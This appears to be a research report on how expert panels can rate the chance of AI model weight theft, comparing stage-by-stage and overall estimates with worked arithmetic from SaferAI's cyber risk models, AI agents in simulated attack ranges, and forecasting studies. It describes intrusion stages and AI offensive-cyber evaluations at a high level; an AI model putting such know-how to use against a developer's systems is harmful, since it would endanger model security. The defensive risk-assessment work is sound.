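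In SaferAI's model, an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every tactic. SaferAI leaves out tactics whose failure would not clearly defeat the whole attack. Experts estimate the chance of completing each remaining tactic, assuming the previous one succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the attack succeeds.

SaferAI argues that assuming success at the previous tactic gives the same result as assuming success at all earlier ones. That is true if an attacker can't reach a tactic without completing everything before it and the expert keeps this in mind. An expert who considers only the latest success will give estimates that are too low. In the earlier example of a target with either weak or strong defences, the route's true chance of success was 0.33 and the product of the stand-alone estimates was 0.13. Considering only the latest success at each stage gives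 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.25.

Some models divide a tactic into techniques, which SaferAI joins with AND, OR or CHOICE. AND and OR work as they do in an attack tree. With CHOICE, any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one. Suppose two independent techniques have a 0.5 and a 0.3 chance of success. AND gives 0.15 and OR gives 0.65. CHOICE gives 0.5 if the attacker knows which technique is better, and 0.4 if the attacker picks at random. Ordinary attack trees have no CHOICE node, so an analyst who puts these alternatives under an OR node will overestimate the chances of an attacker who gets only one try.

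### Why SaferAI rejected full attack trees

SaferAI considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network of each kind but decided against it for three reasons. A single network can't represent how AI's effects vary across many networks. Data about specific network set-ups are scarce. A full tree might also need more estimates than experts could provide, and the many dependencies between those estimates would risk overfitting, meaning a model so detailed that it reflects accidents in its inputs.

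The first reason doesn't apply to a panel that rates routes into one developer's systems, because the panel can draw the actual network, but the other two do. The developer's security team can partly overcome the lack of data by testing its own controls, but it can't easily get hundreds of careful estimates from busy specialists.

For state attackers, SaferAI doesn't divide tactics into techniques. It notes that the methods of OC4 and OC5 attackers are often unknown or highly varied, so a list of techniques would add speculative detail. An expert who estimates a tactic such as initial access as a whole can also allow for methods that nobody has named. But the estimate is harder to check, because a tester can try a specific technique against a real system but can't try everything a top state service might do.

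### How moderate estimates multiply to 6 per cent

The ransomware model for small businesses shows the calculation in most detail. Its baseline describes a criminal group of about ten people without useful AI. Of MITRE's 14 tactics, SaferAI leaves out three and sets two, reconnaissance and the preparation of tools, at 100 per cent. The other nine determine the result:

| Tactic | Baseline chance | Running product |
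|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution (running the attacker's programs) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Collection (gathering files) | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Command and control (keeping contact with the planted software) | 0.90 | 0.111 |
| Impact (encrypting the victim's files) | 0.80 | 0.088 |
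| Discovery and exfiltration together | about 0.72 | 0.064 |

The 0.72 in the last row is inferred from SaferAI's reported total of 6.4 per cent. Each tactic has at least an even chance of success, yet about 15 in 16 attempts would fail. Critics of multiplying estimates distrust this pattern. If each of the nine estimates were 10 per cent below its true value, the true overall chance would be about 17 per cent.

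SaferAI checks the model against reported ransom payments. It assumes that each group makes 200 attempts a year and that a technically successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, because only about 30 per cent of victims pay. That gives each group about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $600 million across all such criminals. The company Chainalysis reported $813 million in worldwide payments for 2024.

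The two totals are reasonably close, but comparing them tests the estimates of attempts, success and payment only in combination. The total would be the same with 400 attempts and a 3.2 per cent chance of success. SaferAI found no usable count of failed attempts, so it estimated one of its figures for attempts from past successes, assuming a success rate of about 10 per cent. That calculation implies about 35 successes a year for a group of ten, whereas the final model implies about 13. A developer could avoid this problem by counting attempts in its own exercises.

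### Simplifications in the models

SaferAI asks for one probability per tactic, even if the attacker has to use the tactic several times. Suppose an intruder must move to a new machine three times, and the chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 because each success makes the next move easier. The right estimate for this tactic, called lateral movement, is the product of the three chances, 0.43. An expert who pictures one typical move will give a much higher figure. SaferAI acknowledges that experts have to consider every use of a tactic at once, and that this may make their estimates worse.

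The models also treat each tactic as either succeeding or failing. They leave out partial exfiltration, which matters for weights because a thief might leave with only some of the files. They also leave out the effect of optional steps that make an attack more likely to succeed.

Setting a tactic at 100 per cent is reasonable when an attack can't begin without it. But the quality of preparation varies, and the estimates for later tactics have to reflect this. If an expert on initial access assumes average preparation, the model leaves out the advantage of an attacker who has spent months preparing, which could be large for an OC5 operation.

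The models also don't account for defenders improving their defences in response to AI. One outside expert reviewed each baseline after seeing the finished figures, which SaferAI admits may have biased the expert's opinions towards those figures.

### What nine experts agreed on

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range, and reasons. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the results, and the experts gave a second set of estimates. The scenario had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. SaferAI reports that such a process takes weeks or months.

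Experts estimated how a factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a certain task from one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of hacking problems. They did not estimate how likely an attack was in general. They could see the baseline values while answering.

The experts disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of recovery. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, but their estimates of probabilities did not. SaferAI points out that a probability can't exceed 1, which may explain both results. If the baseline is 0.7, an expert can raise it by at most 43 per cent, whereas an estimate of the number of attackers can grow tenfold. The shared baseline may also have kept the estimates close together. A panel rating weight theft would have no such baseline,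 so the experts' agreement about probabilities is weak evidence that the panel's members would agree about stages.

SaferAI also tested whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people who recognised their own uncertainty might. The correlation between how wide an expert's ranges were and how far the expert was from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts evidently stayed confident even when they were far from the average. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability.

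The discussion shows more clearly what separate stages can add. Some experts put the chance of success at the final encryption stage near 100 per cent for a very capable AI, because an attacker who had completed the earlier stages would already know the network well. A conditional probability requires this kind of reasoning. Experts found it hard to give one figure for lateral movement because an attacker could either exploit software flaws or deceive people, and AI would help with the two to different degrees. A panel could address this by splitting the stage.

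SaferAI combines the answers by taking a whole set of estimates from one expert at a time, which preserves each person's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 for each of four stages and another gives 0.5. Their products are 0.66 and 0.06, which average to 0.36. Averaging their estimates for each stage first gives 0.7 four times, and a product of 0.24. But if the experts disagree because one of them knows more about each stage, a better-informed estimate would be better than either average.

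SaferAI didn't compare the study's results with holistic ratings. It could have asked the nine experts for the overall chance of a successful attack before showing them the stages. The difference between that estimate and the stage-by-stage result would have shown how much the method changes the answer, but only data on real attempts could have shown which was closer to the truth.

### Why the espionage estimate fell

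In the OC5 scenario, the closest to weight theft, a leading state's top cyber unit breaks into a large weapons contractor to steal design files, source code and project schedules. In the model, the expected annual damage from such attacks fell when the attackers gained access to the strongest AI available in autumn 2025, and all four factors declined.

To save time, SaferAI got this result from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of human experts. The model played five security professionals, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and one human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities were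 often lower, by up to 70 per cent.

SaferAI offers two explanations for the fall. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of that time would mislead and hinder attackers, although they accepted that an OC5 team could mostly avoid this. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

The second effect can reduce an estimate even when the expert thinks AI helps. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve with this mean:

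(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate of an attack's damage has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of 31.7. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 22 but narrows the range to 15–30. The mean falls by 30 per cent, to 22.2, even though the most likely value has risen. Small declines also compound because the model multiplies its four factors. If each falls by 10 per cent, the total falls by about a third.

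AI plausibly added little to an OC5 attack in 2025, since such an attacker already has excellent people and tools. It is much less plausible that access to AI weakened the attacker, because a competent team can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help. The fall is probably better evidence about how the simulated experts describe uncertainty than about espionage. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and AI systems have improved a great deal since it made them.

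### Disagreement over a single stage

An earlier SaferAI workshop dealt with only one stage. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) reported estimates of the chance that a criminal group attacking a large American company successfully develops and deploys malware, assuming its phishing has already succeeded. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent. The experts raised it to between 30 and 35 per cent for attackers using the AI models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for attackers whose AI could solve the hardest problems in a benchmark called Cybench.

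Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. That left five complete sets. The experts worked in two groups, each of which saw the same material. For the fourth of the five benchmark tasks, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, they gave these estimates, in per cent:

| | First estimates | After discussion |
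|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 |
| Group B | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that an AI able to solve such a task would make up for most criminals' limited skills. Group B replied that benchmark tasks are tidy, separate problems, whereas real malware must handle many connected ones. The average of all five final answers is 48 per cent, which none of the experts gave.

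These numbers come from very few people, but they are a reason not to treat agreement in a single workshop as evidence of accuracy. If Murray and colleagues had run only Group B, they would have reported almost perfect agreement on 33 per cent.

They also show that a narrow question can still be unclear. During the workshop, experts asked what defences the company had, how much time the criminals had, and how well they could use AI. A stage-based rating needs answers to such questions for every stage, and multiplying the estimates also multiplies the differences caused by misunderstandings. If two groups differed as much on each of four stages as these groups did on one, their ratings for the whole route would differ almost tenfold.

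### AI systems in simulated networks

Estimates for some stages no longer depend entirely on opinion, because researchers can have an AI system attempt those stages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs AI models through a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and ends with the theft of protected data from an internal database. Each model in the paper's data made five independent attempts, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A model with more tokens can keep trying for longer, as a patient attacker can.

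Such tests record both how often a model finishes and how far it gets, and comparing the two shows whether the steps are equally hard. Suppose a model finishes in three runs out of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of completing each would be 0.3 to the power of 1/32, or 0.963. The average number of steps completed would then be:

0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18

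The three complete runs contribute 32 steps each, so the seven failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. If the model averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, the failed runs would have lasted about 18, which would suggest that the early steps have a higher chance of success than 0.963 and that something harder comes later. If it averaged 12, the failed runs would have stopped after only three or four steps, and the main obstacle would be near the start. A record of where each run stopped is more useful than an average, because one very hard step and several fairly hard ones can produce the same average.

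Measuring progress by stage helps developers see where attacks fail. The same attacker could succeed 30 per cent of the time against each of two networks, but have its failed attempts stopped at the entrance to one and just before reaching the data in the other. In the second network, the attacker would already have taken control of many machines before failing.

The calculation is also a reason not to ask experts about very small steps. If an expert gives each of the 32 steps a 0.95 chance of success, the whole attack has a 19 per cent chance. At 0.99 per step, it has a 72 per cent chance, and few people could reliably tell 0.95 from 0.99. The total is much less sensitive with nine milestones, where estimates of 0.85 and 0.90 for each give 23 and 39 per cent, and a total of 30 per cent requires about 0.875.

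Measured success rates are also uncertain when researchers make only a few runs. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would still fail all five of its attempts about one time in 20, so five failures don't show that the model can't carry out the attack.

### Estimating rare successes from milestones

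When a model rarely completes a task, evaluators can use the milestone method. They start some runs at the beginning and others from each milestone, with the earlier work already done. They measure how often the model gets from one milestone to the next and multiply the rates. If the model succeeds at each of three stages one time in ten, its estimated success rate for the whole task is one in 1,000. Measuring that rate directly would take thousands of runs, while measuring the stages separately would take perhaps a few hundred.

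This is stage-based rating with measurements in place of opinions, and it removes the errors that come from people's reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. It still depends on the list of stages. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a 0.5 chance of success, so the estimated chance of completing the task is 0.06. Suppose the model can also find a shortcut past the second and third milestones, with an independent chance of 0.2. The chance of getting past those two milestones is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the true chance of completing the task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10. Evaluators who count only the planned path will underestimate it by about 40 per cent.

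The starting point for each part can make the overall estimate too low or too high. A model that starts at the third milestone hasn't seen the files and passwords it would have found on the way, which may make the next part harder. But evaluators may also make the next part easier by giving the model a tidy summary and a clean set of tools, when its own earlier work would have left it with disorganized ones. Evaluators can check for both errors on easier tasks, where the model completes the whole task often enough for them to measure its success rate directly and compare it with the product of the success rates for the parts.

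### How a simulated network differs from a laboratory's

In a range with no active defenders, an attacker can act conspicuously, fail repeatedly and still continue. An AI developer's security team may notice and end the operation. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps in 30 per cent of runs without defenders, and defenders would have a separate 2 per cent chance of stopping it at each step. The model would have a 52 per cent chance of never being stopped, so its chance of completing the attack would fall to about 16 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of being stopped at each step, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

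*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts an AI defender into simulated networks. In one set of exercises, the attacker and the defender both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the defended conditions, the defender kept the attacker from capturing any flags, the hidden markers that prove how far an intruder has got. This shows that active defence can completely change the outcome, but it doesn't show how the defence would fare against a skilled human team with AI tools. An attacker who expects a defender would also behave more cautiously than one trained on networks without defenders.

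Two of the exercises start after an earlier intruder has broken in, so their success rates apply only to the later stages of a route, once an attacker has initial access. The designers of a range also have to include weaknesses that an attacker can find, or nobody could complete it. One of the simulated companies, for example, has factory-set passwords and reuses passwords between services. A developer may have removed those weaknesses but have others that no test includes.

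The final stage differs most, because a database is usually much quicker to copy than a full set of weights. Completing a range is therefore better evidence that an AI system can move through a network than that it could get the weights out.

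## How should a panel rate weight-theft routes?

A panel can give every route a quick overall rating, estimate the stages only where a better figure could change a security decision, and investigate when the overall rating and the stage-by-stage result differ widely. The evidence for combining the methods comes from hiring, essay marking and forecasting, so applying it to weight theft is an inference.

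### Reducing the workload

An expert who rated RAND's 38 attack vectors for each of five attacker classes would give 190 overall ratings. If each vector were a route with four stages, rating every stage would require 760 estimates. At three minutes each, the stage estimates would take 38 hours and the overall ratings nine and a half. The 44 vectors of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would need 220 overall ratings or 880 stage estimates. The nine specialists in SaferAI's ransomware study gave only 50 estimates per round.

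The workload is slightly larger because OC3 needs separate ratings for criminal gangs and insiders. RAND put them in the same class because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Rating them separately raises the totals for RAND's list to 228 and 912.

A panel can reduce the work by estimating each shared stage only once. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the 38 vectors "meaningfully distinct", but distinct attacks can still share later stages. If ten ways into a company all lead to the same three stages, rating each route separately takes 40 estimates per attacker class. Estimating the shared stages only once reduces that to 13.

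If the difficulty of the later stages depends on how the attacker got in, the panel can group the ways in by the access they provide, such as an ordinary employee's account, an administrator's account or a device inside the building. Estimating privilege escalation separately for each of these three positions brings the total to 15 estimates, still far below 40.

The panel can reduce the number of estimates further by splitting a case into stages only when that could change a decision. Suppose it applies RAND's 20 per cent limit to whole routes, so that a company must act if an attacker's chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. If the experts are confident that an amateur's chance is below 2 per cent, or that a top state operation's is above 70 per cent, stage estimates probably won't change the decision. If the experts' overall ranges include 20 per cent in 25 of the 190 cases, splitting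 only those 25 into four stages adds 100 estimates to the 190 overall ones, for a total of 290 instead of 760.

This screening fails if the experts' ranges are too narrow. In the experiments for *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long software projects and their subtasks would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1 per cent tails of the students' estimated distributions, where hardly any should have fallen. Splitting the projects, changing the order of the questions and training the students did not widen the ranges enough, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits helped significantly. A security panel should probably ask for generous limits before deciding which routes to leave unsplit.

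Which routes are worth splitting depends partly on the limit, the highest chance of success a company will accept. The results of MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that splitting may help most with routes that have a very small chance of success. But correcting such a route's rating from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent does not change the decision if the limit is 20 per cent. It does if the limit is 1 per cent, so a company with that limit should split many more of its low-rated routes.

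Even when a route is worth splitting into stages, the panel may not need to estimate every stage. A route's chance of success can't be higher than the chance of any one stage succeeding, given that the earlier stages have succeeded. If the panel starts with exfiltration and is confident that its chance is below 10 per cent, the route's chance is below 20 per cent whatever the other three estimates are, and the panel can stop there.

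### Choosing the stages

A useful stage has a success condition that two raters would apply in the same way. Somebody must know about the stage or be able to test it, and the rater must judge it from the position the attacker reached in the previous stage. The four stages used so far could meet these conditions as follows:

| Stage | The attacker starts with | The stage succeeds when the attacker has | Possible evidence |
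|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | No access | Control of one account or device in the company | Phishing exercises, penetration tests |
| Privilege escalation | That account or device | The rights needed to enter the storage system | Penetration tests, staff who manage accounts |
| Reaching the storage | Those rights | The ability to read all the weight files | Storage engineers, outside testers |
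| Exfiltration | Readable files inside the company | A complete, usable copy outside the company's control | Attempts to move dummy files of the same size |

A panel should include the risk of detection in its estimates for the other stages, as SaferAI's ransomware model does, rather than rate it as a separate stage.

Some of the evidence for rating a route comes from tests that RAND already recommends. For security level 3 (SL3), RAND lists ongoing penetration testing and a well-funded outside team that also tests insider threats. For SL4, it adds manual and automated attempts to exfiltrate the weights. A company that runs these attempts has evidence about exfiltration, the final stage, that outside experts lack.

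Well-chosen stages can also clarify disagreements that an overall rating hides. RAND's experts disagreed about limiting how fast systems with access to the weights can send out data. Some called this an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, others ineffective. Comparing each expert's estimates for the exfiltration stage with and without the limit would show how far apart they are. RAND also found that experts agreed more about which measures belong in each security level than about which measures contribute most to security. A panel could ask how much each measure lowers the estimate for a particular stage.

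### How many parts to use

Splitting an estimate into more parts doesn't always improve it. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) points out that analysts had mostly used judgment to decide how finely to split an estimate, although both this choice and the way they recombine the parts can significantly change the result.

Andradóttir and Bier studied the question mathematically in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997). A conditioning event is a case that the expert considers separately, such as "the company's defences are weak", before the analyst takes a weighted average. Earlier analyses had assumed that the expert's precision stays the same however many cases there are. Andradóttir and Bier call this unreasonable, and mathematically impossible for some of the quantities involved. When they let precision vary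 with the number of cases, they found that splitting can always help, never help, or help only near the best number of cases, depending on the situation. They focused on small numbers of cases because these matter most in practice.

A simple example shows why there can be a best number of cases. Suppose the cases are equally likely, and the expert's estimate for each has an independent random error of 0.10. The error of the average is 0.07 with two cases and 0.05 with four, so four are better if the error for each case stays the same. But the expert may know less about four narrow types of company than about two broad ones. If the error for each case rises to 0.16 when there are four, the error of the average is 0.08, and two cases are better.

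*An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradóttir and Bier, 1998) examines which cases to divide an estimate into. When the expert can estimate the probabilities of the cases fairly precisely, the paper's results resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups of similar people. For weight theft, this favours dividing targets by the strength of their defences rather than by, say, city.

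Precise probabilities matter more when the chance of success differs widely between cases. In the earlier example, a route had a 66 per cent chance of success against weak defences and a 1 per cent chance against strong ones. If the expert overstates the probability of weak defences by 10 percentage points, the average chance of success rises by about 6.5 points. If the two chances were 40 and 27 per cent, the same mistake would raise the average by only 1.3 points. Informative cases therefore help most when the company can find out which case it is in.

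These two papers are about weighted averages, so they don't determine how many stages to multiply. Under the error formula given earlier, replacing one stage estimate with two independent ones reduces random error only if each new estimate has less than 71 per cent of the old one's error on the log scale. If the new errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 58 per cent. Two specialists with different evidence might achieve this, but one expert who splits the same knowledge between two estimates probably won't. Three to five stages seems reasonable for most routes, though this is a judgment and hasn't been measured. Routes that the panel wants to compare should have similar numbers of stages, because experts' reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the product more for routes with more stages.

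### When to leave a route whole

An employee whose job includes copying the weights can skip the first three stages. The panel then has to judge only whether such a person would try to steal the weights and whether they would get away with it. These questions are hard to separate because the person's willingness depends partly on the risk of being caught, so a single rating is more sensible for this route.

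The panel should still ask how many people have this access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Suppose each person had an independent one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be 2 per cent with 20 people and 39 per cent with 500, so a rating for "an insider" means little without the number of insiders.

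Methods that the raters can't foresee also need an overall rating, because nobody can list their stages. A panel rating a state attacker can add one branch to the tree for all unlisted methods. If the listed routes together have a 0.30 chance of success and the panel gives the unlisted methods an independent 0.10 chance, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 0.37. The panel should show the 0.10 separately, since it rests on less evidence than the other figures.

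### Collecting both kinds of rating

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a way to combine separate estimates with a holistic judgment. Under their mediating assessments protocol, decision makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance and rate each one independently, using only the facts about that attribute. They discuss the overall decision only after they have all the ratings, unless a fact settles the matter earlier. They then make a holistic judgment instead of applying a formula. In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein add that raters should compare the case with similar ones where possible, which they call taking an outside view.

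A security panel would have to adapt the independence rule, because someone rating exfiltration must know what the attacker has already achieved. The organiser can give each rater a written starting position, such as "the attacker can read the weight files and nobody has noticed", but withhold the other raters' probabilities. The panel then reviews the stages one at a time and gives its overall rating last.

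The best evidence for delaying the overall judgment comes from the Israeli Army. In 1956 Kahneman observed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted success poorly. He had the interviewers score six attributes separately, and a simple average of the scores predicted performance better. An intuitive prediction made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Many hiring studies also show that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

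The evidence is much weaker outside hiring. Kahneman and his co-authors report that members of a venture capital firm thought the protocol saved time and improved several investment decisions, but they say measuring its effects will take years. The army averaged its interview scores, whereas a panel multiplies stage probabilities. The interview results therefore support delaying the overall judgment more than they support any formula for combining the stages.

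An overall judgment made after the stage estimates may also be little more than a summary of them. In *The Effect of Scoring Order*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) asked trained teachers to score 257 school essays on a six-point scale, both overall and on six separate traits. The average overall score was 2.77 when teachers gave it first and 3.00 when they gave it after the trait scores. A separate group that gave only overall scores averaged 2.79. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that the first kind of scoring shapes how teachers approach the second, and they recommend giving the overall score first. One teacher who described her thoughts aloud produced two pages of transcript about the traits and one sentence about the overall score that followed.

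The experiment is weaker than its many essays suggest, because only six teachers scored the traits first. Those six also gave higher trait scores than another group that scored only traits. Neither group had an earlier overall score to influence it, so the six may have been generous markers. Because an essay has no true score, the experiment could test only whether the two ratings were independent, not whether they were accurate.

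Giving the overall rating first has the opposite risk. An expert who has already said 0.40 can choose stage estimates that multiply to about 0.40, perhaps without meaning to. Collecting an overall rating both before and after the stage estimates shows how far the expert's rating moved, though it doesn't remove this risk. The first rating is the better independent check, and the last can reflect everything the panel has discussed.

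Different people can also supply the two kinds of rating, so that an expert's first answer doesn't anchor the second. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked some people to answer quickly by intuition and others to think carefully about their reasons. In one of three studies, 98 people estimated the probabilities of a win, draw or loss in 48 World Cup matches. Averaging the forecasts of ten intuitive or ten analytical judges gave a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), while averaging five of each gave 0.70. Mixed groups also did better at dating historical events and at guessing people's weight from photographs.

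Keck and Tang attribute the improvement to less correlated errors. In the football study, the errors of two people who used the same approach had a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.41 for two people who used different approaches. But the intuitive forecasters had only ten seconds per match, and the analytical ones did not multiply estimates for separate stages. A security expert who spends half an hour on an overall rating may make many of the same errors as a colleague who rates the stages, so combining their ratings could help less than it did in the study.

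A panel of ten could therefore have five experts give overall ratings and five estimate stages, then bring them together. A smaller panel could have each expert give an overall rating first, estimate the stages a few days later, and give a second overall rating after discussion. Both designs are reasonable extensions of the research, but these experiments didn't test them on intrusions.

### When the two ratings disagree

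Suppose an expert rates a route at 0.40 overall, but gives its four stages 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.112. An overall chance of 0.40 implies an average of about 0.80 per stage (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), but the expert's stage estimates have a geometric mean of only 0.58. The conflict is clearest at exfiltration, because with a 0.4 chance at that stage, the route can reach 0.40 overall only if the attacker is certain to complete the other three.

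The person running the session should explain this without suggesting which figure is wrong, then ask whether each estimate assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. Perhaps the expert was picturing an average intruder at each stage. The expert now pictures an intruder who has completed the previous stage, and raises the estimates for privilege escalation to 0.8, reaching the storage to 0.7 and exfiltration to 0.6. The product is now 0.27.

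The panel should next check whether the estimates cover the whole operation or a single try. If the 0.7 for reaching the storage was for one try, and an attacker who fails still has a 0.5 chance of getting there later, the estimate becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. That raises the product of the stage estimates to 0.33, and the remaining gap from the overall rating of 0.40 is smaller than most experts' uncertainty. In this version of the example, the stage estimates were wrong and the overall rating was roughly right.

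The overall rating may instead include a route that the stage estimates leave out. RAND warns that an attacker can steal the weights from less secure copies elsewhere, even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Suppose the original stage estimates correctly gave a 0.112 chance of theft from the main storage, but the expert's 0.40 covered theft from anywhere. The other routes would need a combined chance of 0.32, if they are independent of the first, because 1 − 0.888 × 0.68 is about 0.40. If the expert can name routes that plausibly give that combined chance, neither rating has to change, but the panel must label the stage-based rating as a single route and the overall rating as the total.

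Finally, the expert may have been overconfident in the overall rating. The organiser can restate the original estimates as counts out of 1,000 operations, of which only 112 succeed. If the expert accepts the losses at each stage, has allowed for retries and can't name another route, the overall rating of 0.40 is the figure to change. The expert may have imagined a skilled intruder moving through the network and thought too little about getting terabytes of data out.

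The organiser should also ask whether anything else could stop the attacker. Questions about retries and missing routes can only raise the calculated figures, so if the organiser asks nothing else, the session will tend to justify high ratings. An overlooked obstacle that the attacker has a 0.8 chance of passing would lower the original product from 0.112 to 0.09.

These checks follow from the mathematics of combining stages, but that doesn't mean putting them to experts makes the ratings more accurate. People may change a figure just to make the two ratings agree. One teacher in Singer and LeMahieu's study said she had to remind herself that her scores didn't have to match.

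If the expert can't explain the gap, averaging the two figures is a reasonable last resort. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong recommends combining forecasts from substantially different methods when it is unclear which is most accurate, and starting with equal weights. The simple average of 0.40 and 0.112 is 0.26, and the geometric mean is 0.21. But if the expert estimated each stage without assuming that the earlier stages had succeeded, the panel should correct those estimates before averaging.

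### What to publish

A single score doesn't let a reader repeat the calculation or find the source of a disagreement. For each route that it splits, a panel should publish:

- the overall ratings from before and after discussion, with the number of raters and the spread of their answers
- the estimate and range for each stage, with its starting position and success condition
- the assumed target, including its defences and any additional copies of the weights
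- the attacker's class, whether the attacker is an insider, and the period or number of attempts that the rating covers
- the rule for combining the stages, the routes and the different experts' answers
- the date, and the reason for any estimate that changed after discussion.

The panel's combination rule should state whether the panel averaged the experts' estimates for each stage or averaged the products of each expert's stage estimates. The panel should also give the original probabilities alongside any score from 1 to 5.

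Publishing detailed estimates for a named company could help an attacker find its weakest stage. RAND's SL4 measures include designating details of the weight security system as sensitive. A panel could publish ratings for a target it describes but does not name, and share estimates for a specific company only with that company's security team and authorised reviewers.

In the version of the example where the expert corrected the stage estimates, the entry might describe one OC4 operation of up to a year, by outsiders, against a company with SL3 defences and no additional copies of the weights. It would give the overall rating of 0.40, the original stage estimates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the corrected ones of 0.8, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.6. It would also explain that the expert had at first ignored later tries and success at earlier stages, and that multiplying the corrected conditional probabilities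 gives 0.33.
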